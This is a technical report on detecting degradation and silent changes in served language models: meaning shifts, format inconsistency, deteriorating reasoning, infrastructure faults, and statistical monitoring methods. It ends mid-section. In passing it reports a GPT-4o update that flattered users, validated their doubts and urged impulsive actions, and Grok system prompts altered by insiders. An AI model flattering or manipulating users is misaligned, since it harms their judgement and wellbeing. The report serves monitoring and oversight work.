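# Early-warning indicators of model degradation: meaning shifts under fixed inputs, inconsistency across formats, and deteriorating reasoning

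## The three proposed signals and what they are meant to warn of

Most people use language models through online services, and such a service can get worse while its name, its users' prompts and its uptime stay the same. This is usually called model degradation. An early-warning indicator would be a measurement that changes before the decline reaches users, or at least before anyone has recognised it. In late 2025, contributors to a European policy forum proposed three: the same prompt starts to get answers with a different meaning, the same question gets different answers in different formats, and the model's step-by-step reasoning deteriorates.

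An example of a shift in meaning comes from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025, it named misinformation as the "biggest threat to Western civilization". Musk called the response idiotic and promised a correction, and by the next morning Grok was naming low fertility rates instead, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*, a summary of a New York Times analysis. The meaning would not have shifted if Grok had only reworded its point about misinformation.

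In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) found that AI systems' results on a medical case could differ between question formats. They tested seven systems on 32 cases drawn from real patients. Six scenarios appeared twice, with the same patient and images, once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open question. In one scenario, about a patient with degenerative disease of the neck, only one system passed the multiple-choice version, while all seven passed the open one. Different marking standards may explain part of the gap. A multiple-choice answer needed the right option and sound reasoning, while the doctors passed an open answer if acting on it would have been acceptable care.

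The best-known case of deteriorating reasoning comes from an older paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. One prompt asked whether 17077 is a prime number and told the model to think step by step. The March version wrote out a reasoning chain, the intermediate text before a final answer. It checked whether the number is even, took the square root, listed the primes below that root, considered each as a divisor, and correctly concluded that 17077 is prime. The June version wrote only "No". Over the whole test, the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. The reasoning disappeared and the meaning of the answer changed, but the paper compared only two versions, three months apart, so it cannot show which happened first.

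### An untested list

In late 2025, Jérémy Ruiz named five signals in *Forensic Early-Warning Signals for Behavioural Drift in General-Purpose AI Models*, a post on the European Commission's discussion platform Futurium. They are contradictions between formats such as text and code, new interpretations of identical prompts, varying results on tasks that should always come out the same, reasoning that gets shorter or skips steps, and loops in which a model keeps saying it will verify or try again but never does the task. On 19 December 2025 a reader, Marion Koziol, condensed these to the three above in a comment. Koziol's phrase "degraded reasoning chains" can cover both the skipped steps and the loops, so the only signal missing from the shorter list is varying results. Koziol also posted a version with all five, *Early Warning Signals for Behavioural Drift in General-Purpose AI Systems*,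 but neither that post nor Ruiz's contains any data.

In two replies on 3 January 2026, Ruiz wrote that meaning shifts and format contradictions are useful but often insufficient signals, because some of the most critical instabilities show up as changes in reasoning "long before any visible semantic displacement appears". The original post had already placed meaning shifts before "more severe degradation". Together, the post and replies place changes in reasoning first, then shifts in meaning, then loss of reliability.

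This is the most useful claim in the exchange because a test could disprove it. Anyone can send the same prompts at regular intervals, score the reasoning and the meaning of the answers separately, and see which leaves its normal range first. The causes Ruiz suggests, such as "internal overload" and "optimisation collapse", are much harder to check from the output text alone.

### Why one answer proves little

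A language model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. The model's output distribution is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible answer. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. With two candidates at 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 0.94 and 0.06. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the likelier token approaches one.

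If an unchanged model has a 0.8 probability of answering "yes" and a 0.2 probability of answering "no", two single answers taken a week apart will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Lowering the temperature reduces this variation, and Chen and colleagues set it to 0.1, but this option is becoming less common. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, for example, ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

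The same arithmetic weakens the medical comparison. Of 42 pairs of verdicts, 16 (38%) flipped between formats, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that the format effect is real. But each verdict rests on one conversation, and the systems passed only 20 of the 84 conversations. If each verdict were random at that pass rate, regardless of format, about 36% of the pairs would still flip. The systems are presumably more consistent than that, and the six flips in the same direction on the neck case are hard to explain by chance. Still, repeated runs in one format are needed to determine how much of the 38% is due to format.

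In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) repeatedly asked models for one-word answers, both in ordinary chat and in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Four answers per question were too few to distinguish a fixed habit from chance, so Parikh collected twenty where it mattered. When asked for a colour, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in chat but always did in JSON. This difference is not plausibly due to chance, but it is not a fault, because cerulean is a valid answer.

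Disagreement across formats is normal in models that are working properly. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) describes it even on ordinary benchmark questions, which have right answers. A fall in agreement below its usual level could serve as a warning, but only if someone has already measured that level.

Reasoning also has a normal rate of faults. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 237 solutions that three leading models had written to hard physics questions. Of the 154 with a correct final answer, 24 contained a false step. In 22 of those, the false step did not affect the answer because the model corrected it, it was in a side remark, or the result did not depend on it. The other two reached the right answer without a valid argument. In one, part of the question was whether a mute raises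 or lowers a resonance frequency of a violin. The model correctly answered that the frequency goes down, but it based this on the amplitude, which was the wrong quantity.

Studies that use other tasks and define errors differently have similar results. *GRACE* (2026) checks whether each step keeps to the source text given to the model, and finds that 49.5% of chains with at least one unfaithful step still end in the right answer. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), 79.6% of errors have no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. A remark such as "let me verify this" can therefore be part of a successful repair as easily as part of one of Ruiz's loops. Short chains are also ambiguous, because recent Claude models have an adaptive mode in which, according to Amazon Web Services, the model decides for each request whether to reason at length and how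 much.

### Change and degradation

A served model includes its weights (the numbers learned in training), the software and hardware that run them, the settings, and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the provider places before the conversation. A change to any of these can alter the output distribution. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the successive system prompts that xAI had used. By 11 July 2025, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A business version of Grok without those prompts answered the same questions much more neutrally.

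In this report, a change is any lasting difference in a served model's output, and a degradation is a change that makes the model less reliable or less safe for its use. Many changes are not degradations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's models began putting goblins into their metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards, and that the word's use in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that release. This was odd but harmless for most purposes. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, however, was a degradation. It made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, and OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

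The prime-number test shows how hard it can be to tell a change in behaviour from a loss of capability. In the first published results, reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June. But every number in that test was prime. A critical commentary, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, describes a second test on 500 composite numbers, in which the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On this reading, the model's behaviour had changed but its capability had not, because it had little capability to lose. The March version's chains of reasoning looked careful, but they often listed the possible divisors and then asserted, without dividing, that none of them worked.

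Chen and colleagues nevertheless report a fall in accuracy from 84.0% to 51.1% on 500 primes and 500 composites. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. The composites in the commentary had no factor below 30, which rules out shortcuts, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, at least half of which are even or end in five. The March version could recognize those as composite. A customer whose program sorted ordinary numbers into primes and composites would have been right to call the June version a degradation, whatever it implied about the model's underlying abilities.

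### Three time scales

An early warning can come a few seconds or several weeks ahead, and the shortest scale is a single response. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, study responses that repeat in a loop until they hit the length limit. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it writes. On two of the three models they tested, the typical first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began, early enough for software to stop or restart the response, but on the third it came after the loop had begun.

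Other failures develop over a conversation or an agent session (a task the model works on in many steps), as the model's earlier output feeds into its later output. In the summer of 2025, Google's Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a programming bug, apologized more and more extravagantly, and finally wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times, as reported in PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic*. A Google product lead attributed such episodes to an "infinite looping bug", according to Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug*. OpenAI also uses AI judges to search past conversations for users who grow steadily more upset, a possible sign that the model is serving them badly.

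The longest timescale is the weeks or months of a deployment. Examples include the GPT-4o update, the infrastructure faults that affected Anthropic's Claude models in 2025, and the decline of its coding agent Claude Code in early 2026. Ruiz and Koziol have this timescale in mind, since both write about monitoring models after release.

The scales are connected. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reports endless reasoning loops in 3–5% of requests when sending more than a hundred at once. Each loop occurs within one response, but a provider could track the percentage across its service from week to week. But success at one scale does not carry over to another. A probe that predicts a loop 200 tokens ahead cannot predict whether next week's software release will make loops more common.

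### Onset, notice and lead time

Onset is when a failure or degradation begins, and notice is when users or the provider recognise it. Lead time is how long before onset or notice a signal fires, and it means little unless we know which of the two it refers to.

OpenAI began releasing its GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it started to withdraw the update. Even a perfect monitor of the live service could have caught the fault only about three days earlier, and not before it reached the first users, because the fault was fully present at release. To catch any fault introduced by a release before it affects users, the provider has to test the new version first.

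When a failure builds up gradually, a signal can in principle precede the onset itself. A repetition loop may have precursors in the tokens before it, and an agent session may go wrong by degrees. The goblins fall somewhere in between. They became more common from one release to the next, so the 175% rise after GPT-5.1 was a precursor of what came later. OpenAI examined the rise at the time but did not find it especially alarming.

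A leading indicator must fire earlier than the measure already in use, such as accuracy on a set of scored questions or users' complaints, and at a false-alarm rate that the people who must respond can tolerate. A signal can separate bad cases from good ones and still come too late. De Negri and colleagues found that a rule based only on length identifies looping responses almost perfectly, but it fires only once the response has reached its length limit. They therefore set each monitor's threshold in advance, on separate data, so that no more than a chosen share of healthy responses triggers it, and then measure how early or late its alarms come relative to onset.

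They also compare every monitor with alarms raised at random, and the same precaution matters over weeks. A monitor that fires at random on one day in twenty has a 79% chance of firing at least once in the 30 days before any given incident, so anyone looking back would probably find an apparent warning. Before the GPT-4o release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good and its trial users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers had said, correctly, that its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine.

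## Changes to a served model behind an unchanged name

A program sends a model name with each prompt, but the provider can replace any part of the served model without changing that name.

### What can change

The most drastic change a provider can make is to replace the model with a different one. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many weights. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected a change with their own monitor and matched it to the switch listed in Together AI's public changelog (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). A provider can also keep the model and train it further, for example to block new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

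Quantization stores a trained model's weights at lower precision without retraining it, for instance with 4 bits per number instead of 16. The model then needs about a quarter of the memory and is cheaper to run. But the rounding changes every weight slightly, which also changes the probabilities the model assigns to tokens.

Routing matters because many customers reach a model through a gateway such as OpenRouter instead of directly through its developer. The gateway passes each request to one of several companies that host the same model on different hardware, with different software and sometimes at different precision. Some resellers may also substitute a cheaper model and keep the difference. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites an audit by Gao, Liang and Guestrin of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one provider's service for one model. The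 outputs of 11 endpoints did not match those of Meta's published weights.

The software that runs the model can change too, including the compiler, which translates the provider's code into instructions for the chips. Providers also revise system prompts, sampling settings, the default amount of reasoning and, for coding agents, the harness, the program that gives the model its tools.

### Why identical requests get different answers

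An unchanged served model can give different answers to the same prompt at different times, and random sampling is only part of the reason. Answers often vary even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token and should therefore produce the same output each time.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A language model computes a vast number of sums for every token, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why their order varies. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size determines how the software divides up the arithmetic. With a large batch, each processor core can compute whole sums on its own, but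 with a small one, several cores share a sum and then combine their partial results, which rounds differently. An identical batch would give an identical output, but users cannot control who else is sending requests.

Mixture-of-experts models pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. According to *DiFR* (2025), the choice of sub-networks can depend on the other requests in the batch.

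These tiny differences can visibly change the output. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so a word-by-word comparison would have shown a difference even though the meaning had not shifted.

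The fix is to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 texts came out identical, but a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) still described such methods as poorly suited to real services and used mainly for debugging and verification. In November, *Detent* (2026) reported nearly normal speed. But identical output is guaranteed only while the hardware and software stay the same. Anyone comparing a commercial model's outputs over time should therefore expect some variation and measure it first.

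### Anthropic's faults and Grok's prompts

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults intermittently degraded Anthropic's Claude models for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in unusual detail.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had prepared for an upcoming version of the model that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised that share, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the one before, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The share was much lower for customers who reached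 Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The corrupted tokens came from a configuration error made on 25 August on servers with Google's TPU chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and code contained obvious syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

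The top-k fault was in the operation that picks out the most likely tokens before the software samples one of them. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. The model computed probabilities with 16 bits, but the compiler moved some operations to 32 bits for speed, so operations at different precisions could rank different tokens first. Anthropic added a workaround. On 26 August 2025, it deployed a rewrite that addressed the precision problem and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. The software used an approximate version of top-k to save time, and with certain batch sizes and model configurations the approximation gave completely wrong results.

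This fault was very hard to diagnose because it came and went with unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September because complaints about that model fitted the same pattern. Engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. Anthropic has since switched to exact top-k.

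Users began to complain in early August, but the complaints looked like the usual ones, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when the misrouting was about three weeks old. It deployed a fix on 4 September. Its benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups had all missed the problem. Anthropic says that the evaluations were noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged response could still end in a correct answer. It also says that privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and that the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to any one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with the traffic change of the same day.

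A benchmark could have revealed little at the start. Even if every misrouted request had produced a wrong answer, the score on a test of the live service in early August would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points. With 1,000 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. When 16% of requests were misrouted, the drop could have been large enough to see, but only in a test run on the live service at the time. Anthropic has since promised to run its evaluations continuously on production systems and has added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

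System prompts can do damage without any technical fault. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which users of the large social network X got a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A few lines of text were enough to change what the chatbot told X's users, and apparently one employee could insert them. This is a safety problem as well as a reliability problem, because the same access would let an insider or an intruder plant instructions that are much harder to notice.

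### Log probability tracking

Chauvin and colleagues set out to detect all such changes from outside, cheaply enough to check every hour. Their monitor sends the shortest possible prompt, the letter "x", and asks for a single token. It uses the list that some APIs return with that token, which gives the five to twenty most likely tokens and their log probabilities. Batch noise makes these numbers vary from one request to the next, so the monitor repeats the request N times in each of two periods and averages each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the monitor uses the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher.

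The statistic S is the average absolute difference between each token's mean log probability before and after. Suppose three tokens have means of −0.20, −2.10 and −3.00 before, and −0.26, −1.92 and −3.12 after. The differences are 0.06, 0.18 and 0.12, so S = 0.36 / 3 = 0.12.

In this example, the probability of the likeliest token has fallen from about 82% to 77%. Detecting that fall from sampled tokens alone would take roughly 1,100 tokens from each period for an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level. Log probabilities show the fall directly, with only batch noise affecting them, so ten requests per period can be enough.

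A permutation test can be used to judge whether 0.12 is large relative to the endpoint's noise, without assuming anything about the noise's distribution. If nothing has changed, the labels "before" and "after" are interchangeable. The test pools all 2N responses, splits them at random into two groups of N, recomputes S, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one. If 3 splits in 1,000 reach 0.12, chance is a poor explanation (p = 0.003), but if 300 do, the difference is ordinary noise. The test assumes that an unchanged service behaves the same way in both periods. Comparing a quiet night with a busy afternoon could break that assumption, because the server's batch sizes would differ.

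To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that compares a model with 58 altered versions, some barely different from the original. They made these versions by fine-tuning the model on 1 to 512 real conversations, deleting between a thousandth and all of its weights, or adding random noise to the weights. They did this to five open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, producing 290 variants. They also mixed the test prompts with other users' requests to reproduce batch noise.

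They compared their method with two others. One repeatedly tests the model on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and checks for changes in accuracy on each question. The other is model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin used in their Llama audit. It collects two sets of 50-token answers to 25 prompts, either from two endpoints or from one endpoint at two times, and counts the positions at which any two answers differ. If answers from different sets differ more than answers from the same set, the two sets come from different distributions.

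The methods were compared by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen comparison with a changed model scores higher than one between two samples of the unchanged model. Chance gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Log probability tracking reached 0.915 (95% confidence interval 0.864–0.958), the algebra questions 0.878 (0.802–0.944) and model equality testing 0.670. The first two intervals overlap, so log probability tracking's lead over the algebra questions is uncertain, but it is clearly cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly sampling would cost $0.14 with log probability tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with model equality testing.

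The method was particularly good at detecting deleted weights. It reliably detected the loss of one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions worked only when about one in sixteen was lost, and model equality testing only when one in two was. All three had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources and changes the weights far less.

But TinyChange covers only changes that affect every request. Averaging dilutes a fault like Anthropic's misrouting. While 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, an error of 0.12 in those servers' log probabilities would have moved the overall mean by only about 0.001. The top-k fault might not have changed the reported log probabilities at all, because it arose when the software picked a token, and an API may report log probabilities from before that step.

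Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each 24-hour window with the next, so daily traffic patterns affected both equally. They flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This rule is so strict that it would not have flagged the worked example.

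They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, even though users expect a model with published weights to stay the same. Open-weight models account for so many partly because about four-fifths of the endpoints belonged to companies that host them. But the provider table also implies a higher rate at those companies, about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year, compared with 0.3 at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure. The 0.3 figure is based on only three changes, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

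No one outside the providers knows what these changes were or whether all of them were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 alarms are good evidence that hosted models often change without notice, but they do not show how often the method is wrong in practice.

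Access also limits monitoring. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which makes one-token monitoring there more expensive.

### Tests that need only the text

Largely the same team then developed B3IT, which needs only sampled tokens. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts after which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. At low temperatures, even a small change in their probabilities can greatly change how often each is sampled. Suppose an update puts one of the two tokens ahead by 0.02 in log probability. At temperature 1 their shares become 50.5% and 49.5%, a difference that is hard to notice. At temperature 0.01 the gap is effectively multiplied by 100, and the shares become 88% and 12%. At 0.001 the favoured token is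 sampled practically every time. If one token is clearly ahead from the start, a low temperature instead hides small changes completely. Chauvin and colleagues prove both results for the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

Limited precision and batch noise make exact ties common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. B3IT sends very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. It stores 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and every later check compares three new answers per prompt with the stored ones. With only three answers, a prompt evenly split between two tokens will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks, but all five prompts would do so by chance in only about one check in 1,000.

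On an extended TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model equality testing reached 0.61 at the same price and 0.88 for $67. In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's switch of Mistral models. They counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, so a user following the same rule would have received the alarm four days late.

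Other methods from 2026 test whether an endpoint is serving the advertised model or a substitute. They can also test whether the model has changed since an earlier date, using a sample stored from that date as the reference.

Bruckner's method relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answers 47, and Qwen3-Max answers 42 every time. Bruckner put ten such questions (numbers, colours, animals, a coin flip) to 165 models in four languages and compared the distributions of their one-word answers. With the threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, the method rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors when it used the full set of questions. The method requires an answer without prior reasoning, so Bruckner excluded models that always reason first.

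*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, which also asks for random numbers and strings but can detect a substitute that handles only part of the traffic. A classifier learns what each model's strings look like, and the audit counts replies that would be unusual for the advertised model. In simulations with real responses, 80 queries caught 85% of the cases in which another model answered 30% of requests, with 1.7% false alarms. These figures exclude about a fifth of the model pairs, which were too alike to tell apart. The number of queries needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the diverted share, from 8 for 40% of traffic to 64 for 5%. By extrapolation, a 0.8% share would take about 400. That estimate may be too optimistic for a case like Anthropic's, where the wrong servers were still running Sonnet 4 and its random strings might have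 looked normal.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, collect 50 answers to each of five questions with fixed answer options. A chi-squared test compares the answer counts for each question with the reference, and a formula combines the five p-values so that one very small value dominates. If one question has p = 0.0001 and the other four have p = 0.5, the combined value is about 0.0005. They tested all 240 possible substitutions of one model for another among 16 models. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time.

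*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's knowledge instead of its habits. It asks for numerical facts obscure enough that models disagree, but familiar enough that the reference model answers consistently. A wrong answer is as useful as a right one if the model repeats it reliably. The method first measures how often the reference model contradicts its own earlier answers and takes a cautious upper bound on that rate. It raises an alarm only if the endpoint contradicts those answers significantly more often than the bound. In tests with 16 models, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models.

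| Method | Source | What it sends | Size of one check | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Chauvin and colleagues | The letter "x" | 10 requests per period | $0.14 a year, sampled hourly |
| B3IT | Chauvin and colleagues | Five prompts with tied answers | 15 requests | $2.20 a year, checked hourly |
| One-word fingerprint | Bruckner | Requests for a random word or number | 240 requests for 16 of the 40 question and language pairs | A few cents at most per check |
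| IRIS | Zhang and colleagues | Requests for random numbers or strings | 80 requests in the main test | – |
| Distributional fingerprint auditing | Miao and colleagues | Five questions with fixed options | 250 requests | $0.003–0.048 per check |
| KBF | Fang and colleagues | Questions about obscure numerical facts | 105–681 questions, up to ten per request | Up to $0.67 per check |

The accuracy figures reported for these methods are not comparable. B3IT and log probability tracking have to detect slight changes in a model, while the other four methods mostly have to tell GPT from Claude or a large model from a small one, which is much easier. False-alarm rates also depend on who measures them. When Fang and colleagues ran IRIS on their own set of models, it raised 4 false alarms in 16 checks (25%), compared with the 1.7% its inventors report.

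### Change without degradation

None of these tests measures quality. A single step of fine-tuning on one ordinary conversation often sets off log probability tracking or B3IT, though a user would be very unlikely to notice the difference. One of the 37 alarms in the field study probably came from a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that translates between text and tokens. The names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers hosting the same model, because they used different precision or low-level software. Bruckner found that 10 of 34 such pairs differed more than some pairs of different models, and lists innocent explanations such as updated weights and authorised quantization.

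Small differences in configuration have the same effect. Miao and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the settings or the system prompt. A request for JSON output or for direct answers made their test reject DeepSeek's Flash model in at least 99% of audits. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, minor changes such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit caused up to 31% of audits to fail. Fang and colleagues varied the system prompt, the temperature and the background documents in the prompt. In 30 cases where the model was the same, model equality testing raised 29 alarms and KBF raised none.

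That makes KBF the better tool for accusing a reseller of fraud, but not for noticing degradation. Its questions test a model's factual recall, which a new system prompt doesn't change. The modified Grok prompts of 2025 could well have passed, and so could the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users. A test that doesn't detect harmless prompt changes will tend to miss harmful ones too, because both reach the model in the same way.

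A larger alarm also doesn't necessarily mean greater harm. S measures how far the probabilities have moved after the letter "x", and a large movement can accompany a better model, a worse one or one that is just as good. Chauvin and colleagues accept this. They argue that providers should disclose any lasting change that affects outputs, and they propose their method as a cheap first stage that runs continuously and triggers more thorough tests when it raises an alarm.

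## Shifts of meaning under a fixed prompt

A simple monitor can show that a served model has changed, but finding out whether its answers now mean something different takes more work. The tester first chooses a prompt panel, a fixed set of prompts to send repeatedly. While the model still works acceptably, the tester samples many answers to each prompt, groups them by meaning, and saves the texts and the number in each group as a baseline. The tester later repeats the process with the same prompts and settings and compares the new counts with the baseline.

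### Choosing the panel

A panel of fixed prompts reveals shifts only in the subjects it covers. Maths and coding questions cannot show that a model has begun to refuse reasonable requests, give riskier medical advice or flatter its users, so a panel needs prompts that could elicit each of these behaviours.

Such a panel already exists for refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, which every two weeks asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5 began refusing two articles about abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change.

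AI Watchman sends each article only once per round, and two new refusals were enough to move GPT-5's abortion category from 0% to 20%. To check a similar rise in GPT-4.1, Dai and colleagues sent it several articles 100 more times each. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that article in the regular rounds. If the refusal rate had been 75% all along, the chance of three rounds without a refusal would have been less than 2%, so the rate had probably risen. But nobody had sent the article 100 times in July, so its earlier rate is unknown.

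Repeated sampling at the start also shows how much a healthy model's answers vary by chance. Chen and colleagues put 1,506 opinion-survey questions to GPT-3.5 and found that 27% of its answers differed between the March and June 2023 versions. Two runs of the March version differed on only 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%.

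*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to medical questions in 2022 but only 0.97% in 2025. The study compares different models, and the 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, so it does not show that any model changed while keeping the same name. But a customer who switched to a newer model could have lost the disclaimers without noticing.

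### Displacement and spread

Suppose one prompt in the panel comes from a user who feels better and wants to stop taking prescribed blood-pressure tablets. At baseline, 16 of 20 answers advise asking a doctor first, 3 support stopping, and 1 is a refusal to advise. A month later, 9 advise asking a doctor first, 10 support stopping, and 1 is a refusal.

Total variation measures how far the answers have moved between meanings. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares:

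(|0.80 − 0.45| + |0.15 − 0.50| + |0.05 − 0.05|) / 2 = 0.35

To turn the old counts into the new ones, 35% of the answers would have to change groups. Chance alone can raise this figure above zero. If the baseline shares were the model's true probabilities, it would average about 12% between two samples of 20 answers from the unchanged model.

Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread. It is −Σ p ln p, measured in nats, where p is each group's share of the answers. It is zero when all answers agree and 1.10 when three groups are equally large. Here it rises from 0.61 to 0.86.

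Fisher's exact test can check whether the main meaning has really become less common. If nothing had changed, the 25 "ask a doctor" answers in the two samples would split at least as unevenly as 16 and 9 about 4.8% of the time (p ≈ 0.048). That is weak evidence of a change, especially since a panel of a hundred prompts could produce a few such results by chance and so needs a stricter threshold.

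If the new counts are instead 3, 16 and 1, most answers now support stopping the tablets, total variation is 0.65, and p is below 0.0001. Yet entropy is still 0.61, because it depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on what they mean. If all 20 answers supported stopping, entropy would fall to zero, which would look like an improvement to anyone who treats low entropy as a sign of reliability.

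A monitor should therefore measure displacement and spread separately. Total variation is the better trigger for an alarm, since any change in the shares raises it. Entropy then helps distinguish a model that has become erratic (9/10/1) from one that has settled on a new answer (3/16/1). Someone still has to read a few answers from each group to judge whether the new answer is worse, because a move from 3/16/1 back to 16/3/1 would give the same values on both measures.

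### Sorting answers by mutual entailment

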